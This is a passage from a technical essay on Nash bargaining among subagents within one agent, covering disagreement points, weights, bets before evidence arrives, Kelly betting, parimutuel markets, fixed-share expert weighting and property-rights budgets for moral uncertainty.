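Maximising a weighted sum guarantees no such minimum. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) gives a general example, which we can fill in with numbers for ten parties. One option gives the first party 100 and the others nothing, while the other gives the first party 10 and everyone else 1. With equal weights, the first option has the higher sum, 100 against 19, so nine parties get nothing. The Nash bargain selects the second option, which gives the first party exactly a tenth of its best outcome and everyone else their best outcome.

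If these numbers measured something comparable, such as years of healthy life, choosing the Nash bargain would lose 81 years to give nine people one each. The bargain doesn't depend on the units each party's utility is measured in, which is therefore a weakness whenever we know how to compare the parties' gains. The bargain is more attractive for subagents whose utilities have no common scale.

The guarantee also depends on the subagents being able to draw lots or divide things up. Suppose they have only two options. The first is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the second is worth 1 to Alice and 9 to Bob. With equal weights and no lots, the first option wins because the product of its payoffs is 10, compared with 9 for the second. Bob then gets 1, far below his guaranteed minimum of 4.5, which is half of his best outcome. If they can draw lots, the best plan chooses the first option slightly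 more than half the time. Alice then expects about 5.6 and Bob about 4.9, which is above his minimum.

### What happens if the subagents do not agree

When two people bargain, each usually has something to fall back on, such as the goods that Bill and Jack already own. Subagents in one mind have no obvious fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. Somebody therefore has to choose a disagreement point, and that choice can determine the outcome.

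The farmer's field shows how much the Nash bargain depends on the disagreement point. Maize has an expected value of 8 according to her rainfall records and 2 according to the forecast, while sorghum has an expected value of 6 according to both. The table gives the Nash bargain for equal weights and four disagreement points.

| If the subagents do not agree | Expected utility for records, forecast | Nash bargain |
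|---|---|---|
| The field stays empty | 0, 0 | All sorghum |
| Each gets what the other's favourite crop would give it | 6, 2 | Half maize, half sorghum |
| A coin toss decides whose crop fills the field | 7, 4 | Half maize, half sorghum |
| Each sows half the field | 7, 4 | Half maize, half sorghum |

An empty field would be so bad for both subagents that each expects a large gain from sorghum. The product of their gains is 6 × 6 = 36 for sorghum, compared with 7 × 4 = 28 for a divided field and 8 × 2 = 16 for maize. The records subagent is guaranteed at least 4, half its best gain, and sorghum gives it 6. Yet the farmer sows no maize, just as if she had averaged the two probabilities. With an empty field as the fallback, she would sow some maize only if the records subagent had more than two thirds of the weight.

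If the fallback is a coin toss or a divided field, neither subagent can improve on it without making the other worse off, so they keep it. (The two fallbacks are equally good in expectation.) In these cases the fallback protects the subagents, and maximizing the product changes nothing.

Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer to divide resources, giving each moral theory a share of the person's money equal to its credence and then letting the theories trade. In one example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If each theory spent its half of her savings separately, one half would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories prefer malaria nets to this outcome, so the Nash bargain spends everything on nets. Dividing resources guarantees each subagent at least what it could have achieved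 alone, while still letting them cooperate.

Some choices involve nothing that can be divided between theories. In another example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a person can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. The person gives 10% credence to a theory that recommends pushing and 90% to one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory lottery tickets in proportion to its credence, which would create a 10% chance of pushing the man. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery. That avoids leaving a man's life to chance, but the theory with 10% credence then has no influence on the outcome.

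Using the worst available outcome as the fallback has a different problem, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, a grant-maker torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. A cash transfer programme scores 10 on both theories, a vegan leafleting campaign scores 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and a project to eradicate a disease scores 15 and 9. With equal weights, and each theory's worst score among these three as its fallback, the Nash bargain funds disease eradication. Now add the option of injecting rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraine, which scores −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second. This lowers the first theory's fallback from 10 to −50, and the bargain switches to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest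 ignoring options that are worse than another option on one theory and no better on the other. The axiom on irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent the problem, because it applies only while the disagreement point stays fixed.

A party can also gain by making the fallback worse for others. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an essay by a writer who uses the name Diffractor, shows that rules under which the parties choose their own fallbacks reward them for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If you could do something at no cost to yourself that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, you could demand $500 for not doing it. Diffractor proposes accepting only fallbacks that each party would want to carry out if the talks failed, but leaves the general problem open. Inside one mind, a comparable threat might come from a wish for leisure that could ruin a day's work by causing distraction.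 It seems unwise to grant more leisure for that reason alone.

Measuring gains from a disagreement point is itself a choice. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) shows that Nash's axioms lead to a different deal if the parties instead measure how much each gives up compared with an ideal outcome.

### Where the weights come from

The product doesn't determine the weights either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as exponents, so a theory with 70% credence has a weight of 0.7. This suits subagents that stand for hypotheses, such as the farmer's records and forecast. For people who share a machine, or for several goals in one mind, it isn't clear what the credences would be about. Equal weights are a natural choice for people, but they need justification when one side represents many more people than the other.

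Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents and let credence affect only the disagreement point. Suppose Jane's credence is 90% in the theory that favours births and 10% in the other. The theories' subagents would start with 90% and 10% of her money, but would divide the benefits of trade as equals. By the paper's figures, they would agree to spend about 78% on fertility treatment and 22% on nets. If credence also set the exponents, about 83% would go to fertility treatment. A subagent with a small credence gets a better deal under equal exponents because its credence reduces only its starting share, not its exponent as well.

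Whichever method the agent uses, it must decide whether the weights should change as evidence arrives. If the weights are credences, a Bayesian would expect them to change, and a subagent that predicts badly would lose influence, much as it does by betting. If they stay fixed, they no longer match what the agent believes. Nash's axioms are compatible with either answer because his problem involves only a single deal.

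### Who counts as a subagent

When credences are used as exponents, splitting a subagent into identical copies doesn't change the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that replacing a subagent of weight 0.4 with two copies of weights 0.1 and 0.3 leaves the product unchanged, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The farmer can't give her rainfall records more influence by counting each decade as a separate subagent, as long as those subagents make the same prediction and their combined weight stays the same.

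Splitting a subagent into parts that want different things does change the result. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, gives the example of a person who gives two thirds of their weight to a part that wants to save the world and one third to a part that wants to play video games. An hour of work does twice as much good in the second of five possible situations as in the first, three times as much in the third, and so on up to five times. Before learning which situation the person is in, the two parts bargain over what share of the time to spend working in each.

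If these shares are p₁ to p₅, the wish to save the world values a plan at p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. If the wish to play is a single subagent, it cares only about total playing time, which is 5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅. The Nash bargain is then to play all the time in the first two situations and work all the time in the other three. This gives the wish to play two fifths of the total, more than its minimum of one third, but no playing time in three of the five situations.

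Garrabrant objects that a wish to play is usually a wish to play here and now, and that games in some other situation don't satisfy it. On this view the wish is really five subagents, one for each situation, and each has a weight of 1/15. The rule now maximizes the fifteenth root of

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)¹⁰ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

We can solve this without calculus by first multiplying the five factors on the right by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which rescales utilities and so doesn't affect the answer. The product now has fifteen factors, ten of which equal the value of the work done. Whatever the shares are, the fifteen factors sum to 150, so their average is 10. The product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so each must be 10. This gives working shares of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

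We can also split the wish to save the world, so that each of its five parts cares only about the situation it is in. Then no subagent has anything to trade between situations, and the person works two thirds of the time in each one. The table compares the three versions.

| Share of time spent working | Situation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither wish split | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
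| Only the wish to play split | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Both wishes split | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All three versions give the two wishes the same total weights. The differences come from whether a wish's gain in one situation can compensate for its loss in another. If it can, the bargain can take everything from a wish in the situation that turns out to be real and still meet that wish's guaranteed minimum.

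## Why a bargain made before the evidence still includes bets

Subagents that disagree about the facts can trade across situations. Each gives up what it would get in a situation it considers unlikely and receives more in one it considers likely. Such a trade is a bet, and a Nash bargain can include it if the subagents bargain before they learn the facts.

### The bet on the cake as a Nash bargain

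Suppose Alice and Bob bargain before the robot has seen the cake. They have equal weights, and neither gets any cake if they can't agree. We can call this a *plan bargain*, meaning a single agreement, made before any evidence arrives, about what to do in every case.

The plan bargain is to stake the whole cake on its colour. This bet is worth 27 to each of Alice and Bob, so the product of their gains is 27 × 27 = 729. An even split gives only 20 × 20 = 400. The next-best plans give one person the whole cake if it is the colour that person expects and split it evenly otherwise, for a product of 29 × 18 = 522. Drawing lots between plans can't raise the product above 729, because no plan gives Alice and Bob gains that add up to more than 54, and two numbers with that sum have the largest product when both are 27.

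They would still agree to the bet if each already owned half the cake. Each would get 20 without a deal and 7 more with the bet, and none of the other eight plans would make both better off. But if they were only 60% confident, both would prefer an even split.

The timing of the bargain matters just as much. Suppose the rule and the equal weights stay the same. If Alice and Bob bargain after the robot has looked, they have nothing left to bet on, and they share every cake. If they bargain before it looks, they never share a cake.

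### How the weights shift inside the bargain

The cake is an instance of a general result. A Nash bargain is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own beliefs, so Critch and Russell's theorem applies to it, and each party's later weight depends on how well it predicted. We can also work out the starting weights. Suppose a subagent has exponent *w* in the Nash product and expects a gain of *x* from the bargain. The inequality behind the guaranteed minimum implies that the bargain also maximizes a weighted sum of expected gains, in which this subagent's weight is *w*/*x*. Once observations arrive, its weight becomes

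(*w*/*x*) × P(observations)

where P is the probability its own prior gave to them.

Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5/27. With equal weights, Alice gets all of a red cake, as she did under the weighted sum. The bargain guaranteed Bob an expected gain of at least 15, but only at the time he made the deal.

The Nash product favours a party that would otherwise gain little, because dividing by *x* gives that party a large weight. But this division happens only once, at the start, while the probabilities keep multiplying as evidence arrives. A larger exponent wouldn't necessarily let Bob keep his half either. He and Alice gain equally from the bet, so their starting weights are in the same ratio as their exponents, and the bet remains the Nash bargain as long as his exponent is between 2/11 and 9/11.

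### Possible selves as owners of the money

Garrabrant makes the same connection in the opposite direction, starting with a bet and finding a bargain in it. Suppose a bettor has $100, is 60% sure that a coin will land heads, and can bet any amount up to $100 on either side at even odds. Betting everything on heads gives the highest expected wealth, $120, but leaves the bettor with nothing if the coin lands tails.

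Garrabrant suggests thinking of this as a decision for two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Each owns a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self stakes its $60 on heads, and the tails self stakes its $40 on tails. These stakes mostly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which yields $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails.

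The two selves would reach the same outcome by Nash bargaining. Suppose each cares only about the money it will have if it turns out to exist, values every dollar equally, and gets nothing without a deal. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, a bet of *b* dollars on heads scores

(100 + *b*)^0.6 × (100 − *b*)^0.4

The two bracketed amounts always add up to 200, and the product is largest when they are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. That makes them 120 and 80, so *b* is 20. Each self gets exactly its guaranteed minimum, which is its exponent times the $200 it would have had if the whole sum had been bet on its side.

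The logarithm of this score is the expected logarithm of wealth. Gamblers and investors call maximizing it Kelly betting, and they usually defend the rule by its long-run results. Someone who staked everything on each of ten such tosses would have an expected wealth of about $619, but a 99.4% chance of being broke. Garrabrant's argument concerns fairness between possible selves, so it applies even to a single toss. It also doesn't require money to become less valuable as a person gets richer. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an essay that reconstructs Garrabrant's theory step by step, counts this as an advantage because it finds the usual assumption that money has logarithmic value unconvincing.

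If the selves do value each extra dollar less as they get richer, the Nash bargain leads them to bet less. Suppose utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus wealth. An expected-utility maximizer with that utility function would still bet about $20, but the selves would bet only about $17 under the Nash bargain. Garrabrant hesitates to use such a utility function, partly because the bets would no longer combine as neatly as they do in the next example.

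The two selves also need to bargain when the odds are unfair. If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, separate bets of $60 on heads and $40 on tails leave $117 after heads and $78 after tails. Betting on both sides wastes money, so under the Nash bargain they place a single bet of about $17.90 on heads. The heads self still gets $117, while the tails self gets about $82.

### Why the bets reproduce Bayesian updating

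Garrabrant then adds two friends, Kelly and Marge. Kelly has $100 and is 90% sure of tails. Marge has $200 and thinks Garrabrant and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance. All three divide their money between heads and tails in proportion to their credences, and the coin lands heads.

| | Wealth at first | Credence in heads | Net bet | Wealth after heads | New credence in heads | Next bet |
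|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | 60% | $24 on heads |
| Kelly | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | 10% | $16 on tails |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70, about 53% | $8 on heads |

Marge's bet always equals the combined bet of the other two, and her wealth equals their combined wealth. She updates by Bayes' rule. Garrabrant gave heads a probability six times as high as Kelly did, so after the coin lands heads, Marge considers Garrabrant six times as likely to be right. Her credence in heads on the next toss becomes 6/7 of 60% plus 1/7 of 10%, which is 37/70. Garrabrant and Kelly don't change their minds, but Garrabrant now has six times as much money as Kelly.

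The match is exact because each of them stakes a fraction of their wealth on heads equal to their credence in heads, and a winning stake doubles. Both stakes double, so the ratio of their wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their credences, just as Bayes' rule would update the odds between two hypotheses. We can also divide what happened into two bets. Garrabrant and Kelly together bet $60 on tails against the outside world and lost it. They also bet with each other over who would control the pair's remaining money, and Garrabrant won six sevenths of it.

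*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* derives Bayes' rule directly from a bargain. Every way the world could be is a subagent that wants as much probability as possible, and its exponent is its prior probability. Suppose three possibilities start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and an observation rules out the last. The other two divide the full 100% in the ratio of their exponents, which gives them 62.5% and 37.5%, the same as Bayes' rule. (The excluded possibility gets nothing, which makes the product zero, so the derivation lets the probability of the observation approach 100% instead of setting it there at once.)

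These bargains guarantee at least $80 to whichever possible self turns out to exist, so the person can't go broke on the toss. They give much less protection to a lasting point of view. Kelly's opinion controlled half of the pair's money before the toss and a seventh of it afterwards. After five heads in a row, Kelly would have about 3 cents and Garrabrant about $249. Kelly would never quite reach zero, because she always puts something on heads.

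### Proportional control and winner-take-all

Kelly still does better than she would if each bettor staked everything on the outcome they considered more likely, which would leave both her and Marge broke after the first toss. Garrabrant compares staking everything to majority rule, because a view with 51% of someone's credence would control all of their money. Dividing the money in proportion to credence resembles proportional representation.

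Under majority rule, the result also depends on how we group the bettors. Garrabrant's $100 on heads and Kelly's $100 on tails would cancel out, but Marge, who has their combined wealth and the average of their opinions, would bet $200 on tails. Anyone who could decide which views to merge could control the bet. Proportional betting at fair odds prevents this because merging Garrabrant and Kelly into one bettor doesn't change the total bet.

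*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* considers two groups that each bargain internally and then bargain with each other. If the groups have something to fall back on when they can't agree, the outcome can differ from that of a single Nash bargain among all the members. Garrabrant's example avoids this problem by setting everyone's fallback at zero.

### The racetrack result of Eisenberg and Gale

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had already connected betting with the Nash product in 1959, in a study of racetrack betting pools. In such a pool, the people who backed the winning horse divide all the money in proportion to their stakes. In Eisenberg and Gale's model, each bettor has a fixed budget and their own probabilities, and bets on whichever horses offer the highest expected return at the current odds. These bets change the odds, so others may want to move their money. *Racetrack Betting and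 Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) explains Eisenberg and Gale's proof that there is exactly one set of odds at which no one wants to move their money.

Agrawal, Megiddo and Armbruster (2009), in *Equilibrium in Prediction Markets with Buyers and Sellers*, set out the calculation that finds these odds. It chooses the bets that maximize

b₁ log(R₁) + b₂ log(R₂) + …

where b₁ is the first bettor's budget and R₁ is the return that bettor expects, by their own probabilities. This is the logarithm of a Nash product, with budgets as exponents and a return of zero as the disagreement point. Bettors who pursue only their own profit thus end up with the plan bargain they would have struck over the pool.

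*Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method* (Patz and Picur, 1975) works through a race with three horses and three equally wealthy bettors. We'll call the bettors Ann, Ben and Cara and give them a dollar each.

| | Chance of horse 1, 2, 3 | Stakes | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | $1 on horse 2 | $1.50 |
| Ben | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | $1 on horse 1 | $1.50 |
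| Cara | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 50 cents each on horses 1 and 3 | $1.20 |

Ann considers horses 1 and 2 equally likely to win, but backs horse 2 because it pays $3 per dollar staked and horse 1 pays only $2. All three bettors expect to profit and to receive more than the guaranteed minimum of $1, a third of the pool. If horse 1 wins, Ann is left with nothing.

A subagent can lose all its money in a bargain even if it predicted almost as well as the others. Ann's forecast was only slightly worse than theirs, so a Bayesian who had trusted the three equally would lower her share of that trust only from 33% to 27%. Her weight in the bargain also falls only from 31% to 25%. She still loses everything because an extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she has, so maximizing a weighted sum gives every dollar to whoever has the highest weight.

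Ann would have kept 81 cents if all three had divided their stakes in proportion to their credences. Freeman and Pennock (2018), in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, note that dividing stakes this way is the best policy for a bettor with logarithmic utility. Garrabrant's possible selves also bet this way. Ann therefore spreads her money if she is treated as several possible selves, but stakes everything on one horse if she is treated as one subagent.

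The odds in the pool also don't match the bettors' average opinion. Half of the money is on horse 1, which the three bettors on average give a 62% chance, and a sixth is on horse 3, which they give 11%. Brown and Lin suggest this may partly explain why real racetrack crowds bet too little on favourites and too much on outsiders.

Freeman and Pennock prove that such a pool is Pareto-optimal, but also that a bettor can gain by lying. In their example, three people with a dollar each give an event probabilities of 40%, 67% and 80%. The person at 67% expects no profit from reporting honestly, but about 6 cents from reporting 60%, because this improves the odds. In their simulations with forecasts from a real contest, opportunities to gain by lying were rare and mostly disappeared as the number of bettors grew. An agent with only two or three subagents couldn't count on these opportunities being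 rare.

The pool matches the Nash bargain only if the disagreement point is zero. *Concave Generalized Flows with Applications to Market Equilibria* (2011) describes a related market in which traders keep the goods they brought if they can't agree. The Nash product then uses each trader's gain over keeping those goods, and the market may have no equilibrium prices.

### Thompson sampling and the suitcase lock

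Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial and error, also gives hypotheses control in proportion to their credence. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence, and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. If the farmer had equal credence in her two views, she would toss a coin to decide whether to plant the whole field with maize or sorghum. These probabilities change as new evidence changes the credences.

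Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration Arithmetic Exploitation* shows that this too is a kind of Nash bargain. Each hypothesis's utility is the probability that the agent takes its favourite action, and the bargain maximises the product of these utilities, each raised to the power of the hypothesis's credence. If every hypothesis has a different favourite, the product is largest when the agent takes each action with probability equal to the credence of the hypothesis that favours it. A hypothesis can't gain influence by predicting an enormous reward, since the size of the reward doesn't enter the calculation.

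Ignoring the size of rewards can lead to bad choices, as one of Garrabrant's readers pointed out. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock, and a correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and not guessing 9. If each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, the best action under each is to enter that combination. Thompson sampling therefore keeps guessing, with an expected reward barely above 1 each time, although not guessing is worth 9 under every hypothesis.

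A Nash bargain over the rewards themselves would select passing. Garrabrant agreed that the hypotheses could bargain this way, but replied that the outcome would depend on the zero from which we measure their gains. Thompson sampling has a fairly natural zero, which is having no chance of getting one's favourite action. This advantage matters little in the lock example, because the bargain selects passing for any common zero up to 9. It matters more for the farmer, whose choice of crops depends on her subagents' fallback.

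The reader also noticed that the problem disappears if we treat the combination as random within a single hypothesis. A subagent with that hypothesis would calculate that passing is better. As with Ann's bets, the outcome depends on which uncertainties we divide among separate subagents and which we leave inside one.

### Bargaining with side payments

Critch suggested that future work could use bargaining among subagents to decide what the whole agent does. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* proposes a way to do this. The agent would maximize the product of the subagents' gains instead of a weighted sum, measuring each gain relative to what that subagent would get without a trade. The subagents could also make side payments to each other.

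The essay's example shows why payments matter. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If they can trade only tokens, the Nash bargain gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens, which are worth $1 billion to him, and gives her half that amount. Bob still ends up with $500 million, but Alice now gets $500 million instead of 50 cents.

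Subagents in one mind usually have no money to pay each other. According to the essay, the parties' weights already serve this purpose in Critch and Russell's scheme. Replacing the sum with a product would change each party's starting weight, but if the bargain covers the whole plan, weight would still shift towards whichever party predicts better. Allowing side payments would, if anything, give the parties more to bet with. Bob might turn down a bet on the cake because he needs his half, but accept one for money or for influence over a later decision.

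## Four ways to keep a share from being bet away

A plan bargain allows bets because it settles what to do in every case before anyone knows which case is real. To stop Bob from losing his half of the cake on a bet, the group can bargain again after each observation, put a floor under each subagent's weight, give each subagent its own budget, or refuse certain bets. Each rule protects something different and gives up some expected utility, which Alice and Bob can calculate from their own beliefs.

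### Bargaining again at every decision

In a *stepwise bargain*, the subagents make a new Nash bargain at each decision, after seeing the evidence so far. Each subagent's weight stays the same from one bargain to the next, however well or badly it predicted.

Suppose the robot opens the box, finds a red cake, and only then asks Alice and Bob for a deal. With equal weights and the same fallback as before, the Nash bargain is an even split, whatever the colour. Before the box is opened, each therefore expects 20, compared with 27 under the plan bargain, so protecting their shares this way leaves each of them 7 worse off by their own beliefs.

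In return, each subagent's guaranteed minimum gain now holds at every decision, not only at the start. Bob's minimum is 15 per cake, whatever the colour, and he gets 20.

A stepwise bargain stops only those bets that need a later decision to pay out. It stops them because earlier promises have no force. Bob may have agreed yesterday to give up any red cake, but today's bargain starts afresh and he can ask for half. The protection fails if the parties can settle tomorrow's outcome by acting today. For example, while the box is shut, Alice and Bob would both favour giving $100 each to a friend, with instructions to pay whoever is right about the colour.

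### Experts who bargain after the data arrive

In the cake example, stepwise bargaining trades expected gain for security. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that it can also slow a group's response to evidence. Their experts all want the same outcome but disagree about which treatment works. They can bargain over how to use the data before seeing them, or over what to do after seeing them.

Data don't always end such disagreements. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo cite research on whether the death penalty deters murder, in which models that differ only in plausible assumptions give estimates ranging from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lost.

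We can add numbers to one of their examples. An illness has one of two causes, and there is a drug for each. The right drug is worth 2, the wrong drug is worth −4, and no drug is worth 0. One doctor is 90% sure of the first cause, and another is 90% sure of the second. A test identifies the cause correctly 80% of the time. If either doctor refuses a drug, the patient gets none.

If the doctors bargain before the test, they agree to follow its result. This plan is worth 0.8 to each of them (80% of 2 minus 20% of 4). If they bargain afterwards, they give no drug. For example, if the test points to the first cause, the second doctor's credence in that cause rises from 10% to only 31%. That doctor refuses to give the drug, because it is worth giving only if the credence is above two thirds. Results for the first cause would have to outnumber results for the second by three to change that doctor's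 mind. Under the plan, one result is enough for them to give the drug. If each doctor were completely certain, no number of tests would change their minds.

The difference arises because the two methods weight the experts differently. Under the plan, an expert's influence rises or falls with the probability that the expert's prior gave to the data. That probability has no effect on a bargain struck after the data are seen. Instead, the expert with the smallest expected gain from a treatment has the most influence on the decision about it, and this is usually the expert whom the data have persuaded least. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that, with two possible states of the world and a smooth range of treatments, bargaining afterwards always responds more weakly to strong evidence than the plan does.

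The doctors' 0.8 is a more serious objection to stepwise bargaining than Alice and Bob's 7, because it is a loss whichever cause is the real one, while the 7 is a loss only according to beliefs that contradict each other.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo treat the agreement made beforehand as the ideal, but think it often can't be achieved. The experts would have to plan for every possible dataset and then refuse all requests to reopen the deal. Some institutions do enforce such commitments. Research journals and government agencies, for example, increasingly require scientists to say how they will analyse their data before they collect it.

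### A floor under the weights

A group can also let its weights respond to evidence but stop them from falling too far. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) presents a rule of this kind for combining experts' forecasts when the best expert changes over time. An expert who has been wrong for years may be about to become right, so the forecaster should keep some weight on every expert.

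Their method, called *fixed share*, has two steps. First, each expert's weight shrinks according to the size of its latest error. As Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, explain, this step is exactly Bayes' rule if the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened, and the method applies the errors at full strength. Then every expert gives up the same fraction α of its weight, and the method divides the proceeds equally. If *w* is an expert's weight after the first step and there are *n* experts, its new weight is

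w′ = (1 − α)w + α/n

No expert's weight can then be below α/*n* when the next forecast is due.

Suppose the farmer uses this rule with α = 0.1. After one dry summer, Bayes' rule cuts the weight of her rainfall records from 50% to 20%, and the second step raises it to 23%. After five dry summers in a row, the records would have about 0.1% under Bayes' rule alone, but 6.6% with fixed share. From 6.6%, two wet summers would bring them back above half.

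The rule takes part of every expert's weight each time, even when nobody is near the floor. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) compares it with a method that leaves the weights alone unless one falls below α/*n*, and then moves them to the nearest set with no weight below that floor. The paper proves almost the same limits on the forecaster's losses for both methods, but the subagents' shares can differ. Under the second method, the farmer's records would stay at 20% after the first dry summer, because 20% is well above the floor of 5%.

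Bousquet and Warmuth change who receives the tax. In one version, the method divides it according to the average of all past weights, so an expert who was once influential gets more back than one who never was. This works well when the best expert keeps changing but is usually one of the same few. But the equal starting weights count for less in the average as the rounds accumulate. After *t* rounds, an expert with no successes is guaranteed a weight of only α/(*tn*), which falls towards zero as *t* grows.

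### What a floor is worth in cake

A subagent with a guaranteed minimum weight can still get no cake. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the cake is red, and α is 0.2. Bayes' rule lowers Bob's weight to 10%, and the floor rule raises it to 18%. If the robot maximizes a weighted sum, giving Alice everything scores 24.6 and splitting the cake scores 20, so Bob gets nothing. He would need a weight of at least one third to get a share, which requires an α of at least about 0.58.

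The floor helps Bob more if the robot uses the new weights as exponents in a stepwise Nash bargain. Alice and Bob then draw lots, with a 46% chance that Alice gets the whole cake and a 54% chance that they split it evenly. Bob expects 10.8 and Alice expects 24.6. Without the floor, the exponents would be 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Bob would expect only 6.

Before the box is opened, each of them expects about 23.2 from the bargain with the floor and 24.9 from the bargain without it, so each expects to lose 1.7 by having the floor. Both think they will probably win, so both see the floor mainly as a reduction in their winnings.

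A floor also has to be impossible to sell. If Bob can promise Alice all his future top-ups in exchange for better odds today, he can bet away the floor too.

### Half-Kelly betting

Some gamblers and investors stake only half of what Kelly betting recommends. Garrabrant interprets this as a rule for dividing money between the bettor's own opinion and the market's opinion as shown by the odds.

The bettor from earlier has $100, is 60% sure of heads, and can bet at even odds. Kelly betting stakes $20. Suppose the bettor instead assigns $50 to their own view and $50 to the market's, and applies Kelly betting to each. They stake a fifth of the first $50 and none of the second, because a bet at these odds has no expected profit under the market's view. The total stake is $10, half the original Kelly bet.

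For a single bet, this is the same as Kelly betting with a 55% credence in heads, the average of the two views. The methods differ on later bets. If the coin lands heads, the share for the bettor's own view grows to $60, while the market's share stays at $50. A Bayesian would keep those shares, because heads is evidence for the bettor's own view, and would stake $12 on the next toss. A half-Kelly bettor moves $5 from the first share to the second, making them equal again, and stakes $11.

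Garrabrant describes this payment as a subsidy to deference. It gives the market's view control of half the money at the start of every bet, even if the bettor keeps profiting. After a loss, the payment goes the other way. This is the extreme case of the fixed-share formula, α = 1, in which the weights return to equality every time and the bettor never learns which view to trust.

This is wasteful by the bettor's own beliefs, since it halves the expected profit on the first toss from $4 to $2. Garrabrant defends it on the grounds that people can't fully trust their own reasoning or updating. If so, a run of good results might be weaker evidence of skill than Bayes' rule implies. The argument supports some subsidy but gives no reason for it to be exactly half.

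### Separate budgets

A budget gives a subagent control of resources instead of a weight in a joint decision. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* works out in detail an arrangement that Kaczmarek and colleagues also favour, in which moral theories own shares of a person's money in proportion to the person's credence in them. In Lloyd's version, each theory's representative also owns a share of the person's working time and may sign contracts with the others. Plant (2022) explores a similar arrangement in *Wheeling and dealing*.

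Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd's system budgets 60% of the money for health. Lloyd compares this with the Nash bargain between moral theories that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied. If the fallback is a lottery for control of the money, the bargain depends on each theory's risk aversion. A health theory that is strongly risk-averse about donations will accept less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. In Lloyd's example, its share falls from 60% to about half. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's share, and the budget prevents this.

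Lloyd does not extend the argument to uncertainty about facts. People often spread their money in that case too, but Lloyd regards this as a bias. For example, investors who can choose between four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into shares. On Lloyd's view, the farmer need not let her rainfall records decide how a fixed part of her field is used.

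### Whether the budgets can be traded

Much of the appeal of Lloyd's budgets is that they can be traded. In one example, Kathleen is torn between a theory that favors researching climate change and one that favors giving money to health charities. The first theory can trade its money and wages for some of the second's working hours. Kathleen then spends more of her career on research and gives everything she can spare to health charities.

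In another example, two theories with equal budgets face one decision now and another later. One theory has far more at stake in the first decision, and the other has far more at stake in the second. If each spends its own half both times, the result is worth 750 to each theory. If they trade so that each fully controls the decision in which it has more at stake, the result is worth 1,100 to each. A ban on all trade would protect the budgets, but it would leave each theory 350 worse off here, even though this trade involves no bet.

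Bets are rare in this system for a different reason. Lloyd assumes that all representatives share the factual beliefs that the person's evidence supports. According to Lloyd, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same assumption without stating it. The theories in their model therefore have no factual disagreement to bet on. They also own nothing they could sell, but they can exchange concessions if the person holds one bargain over several decisions rather than a separate bargain for each.

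The two theories can still insure each other. In Lloyd's example, a person has 100 units of money to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. The first theory would regard some of the second theory's later spending as a disaster, so it lets the second theory choose how to spend all of the first 100 units. In return, if the later money arrives, the first theory will control about 75 units of it instead of 50. The deal raises the first theory's expected value from 0 to about 36, and the second's from 100 to about 115.

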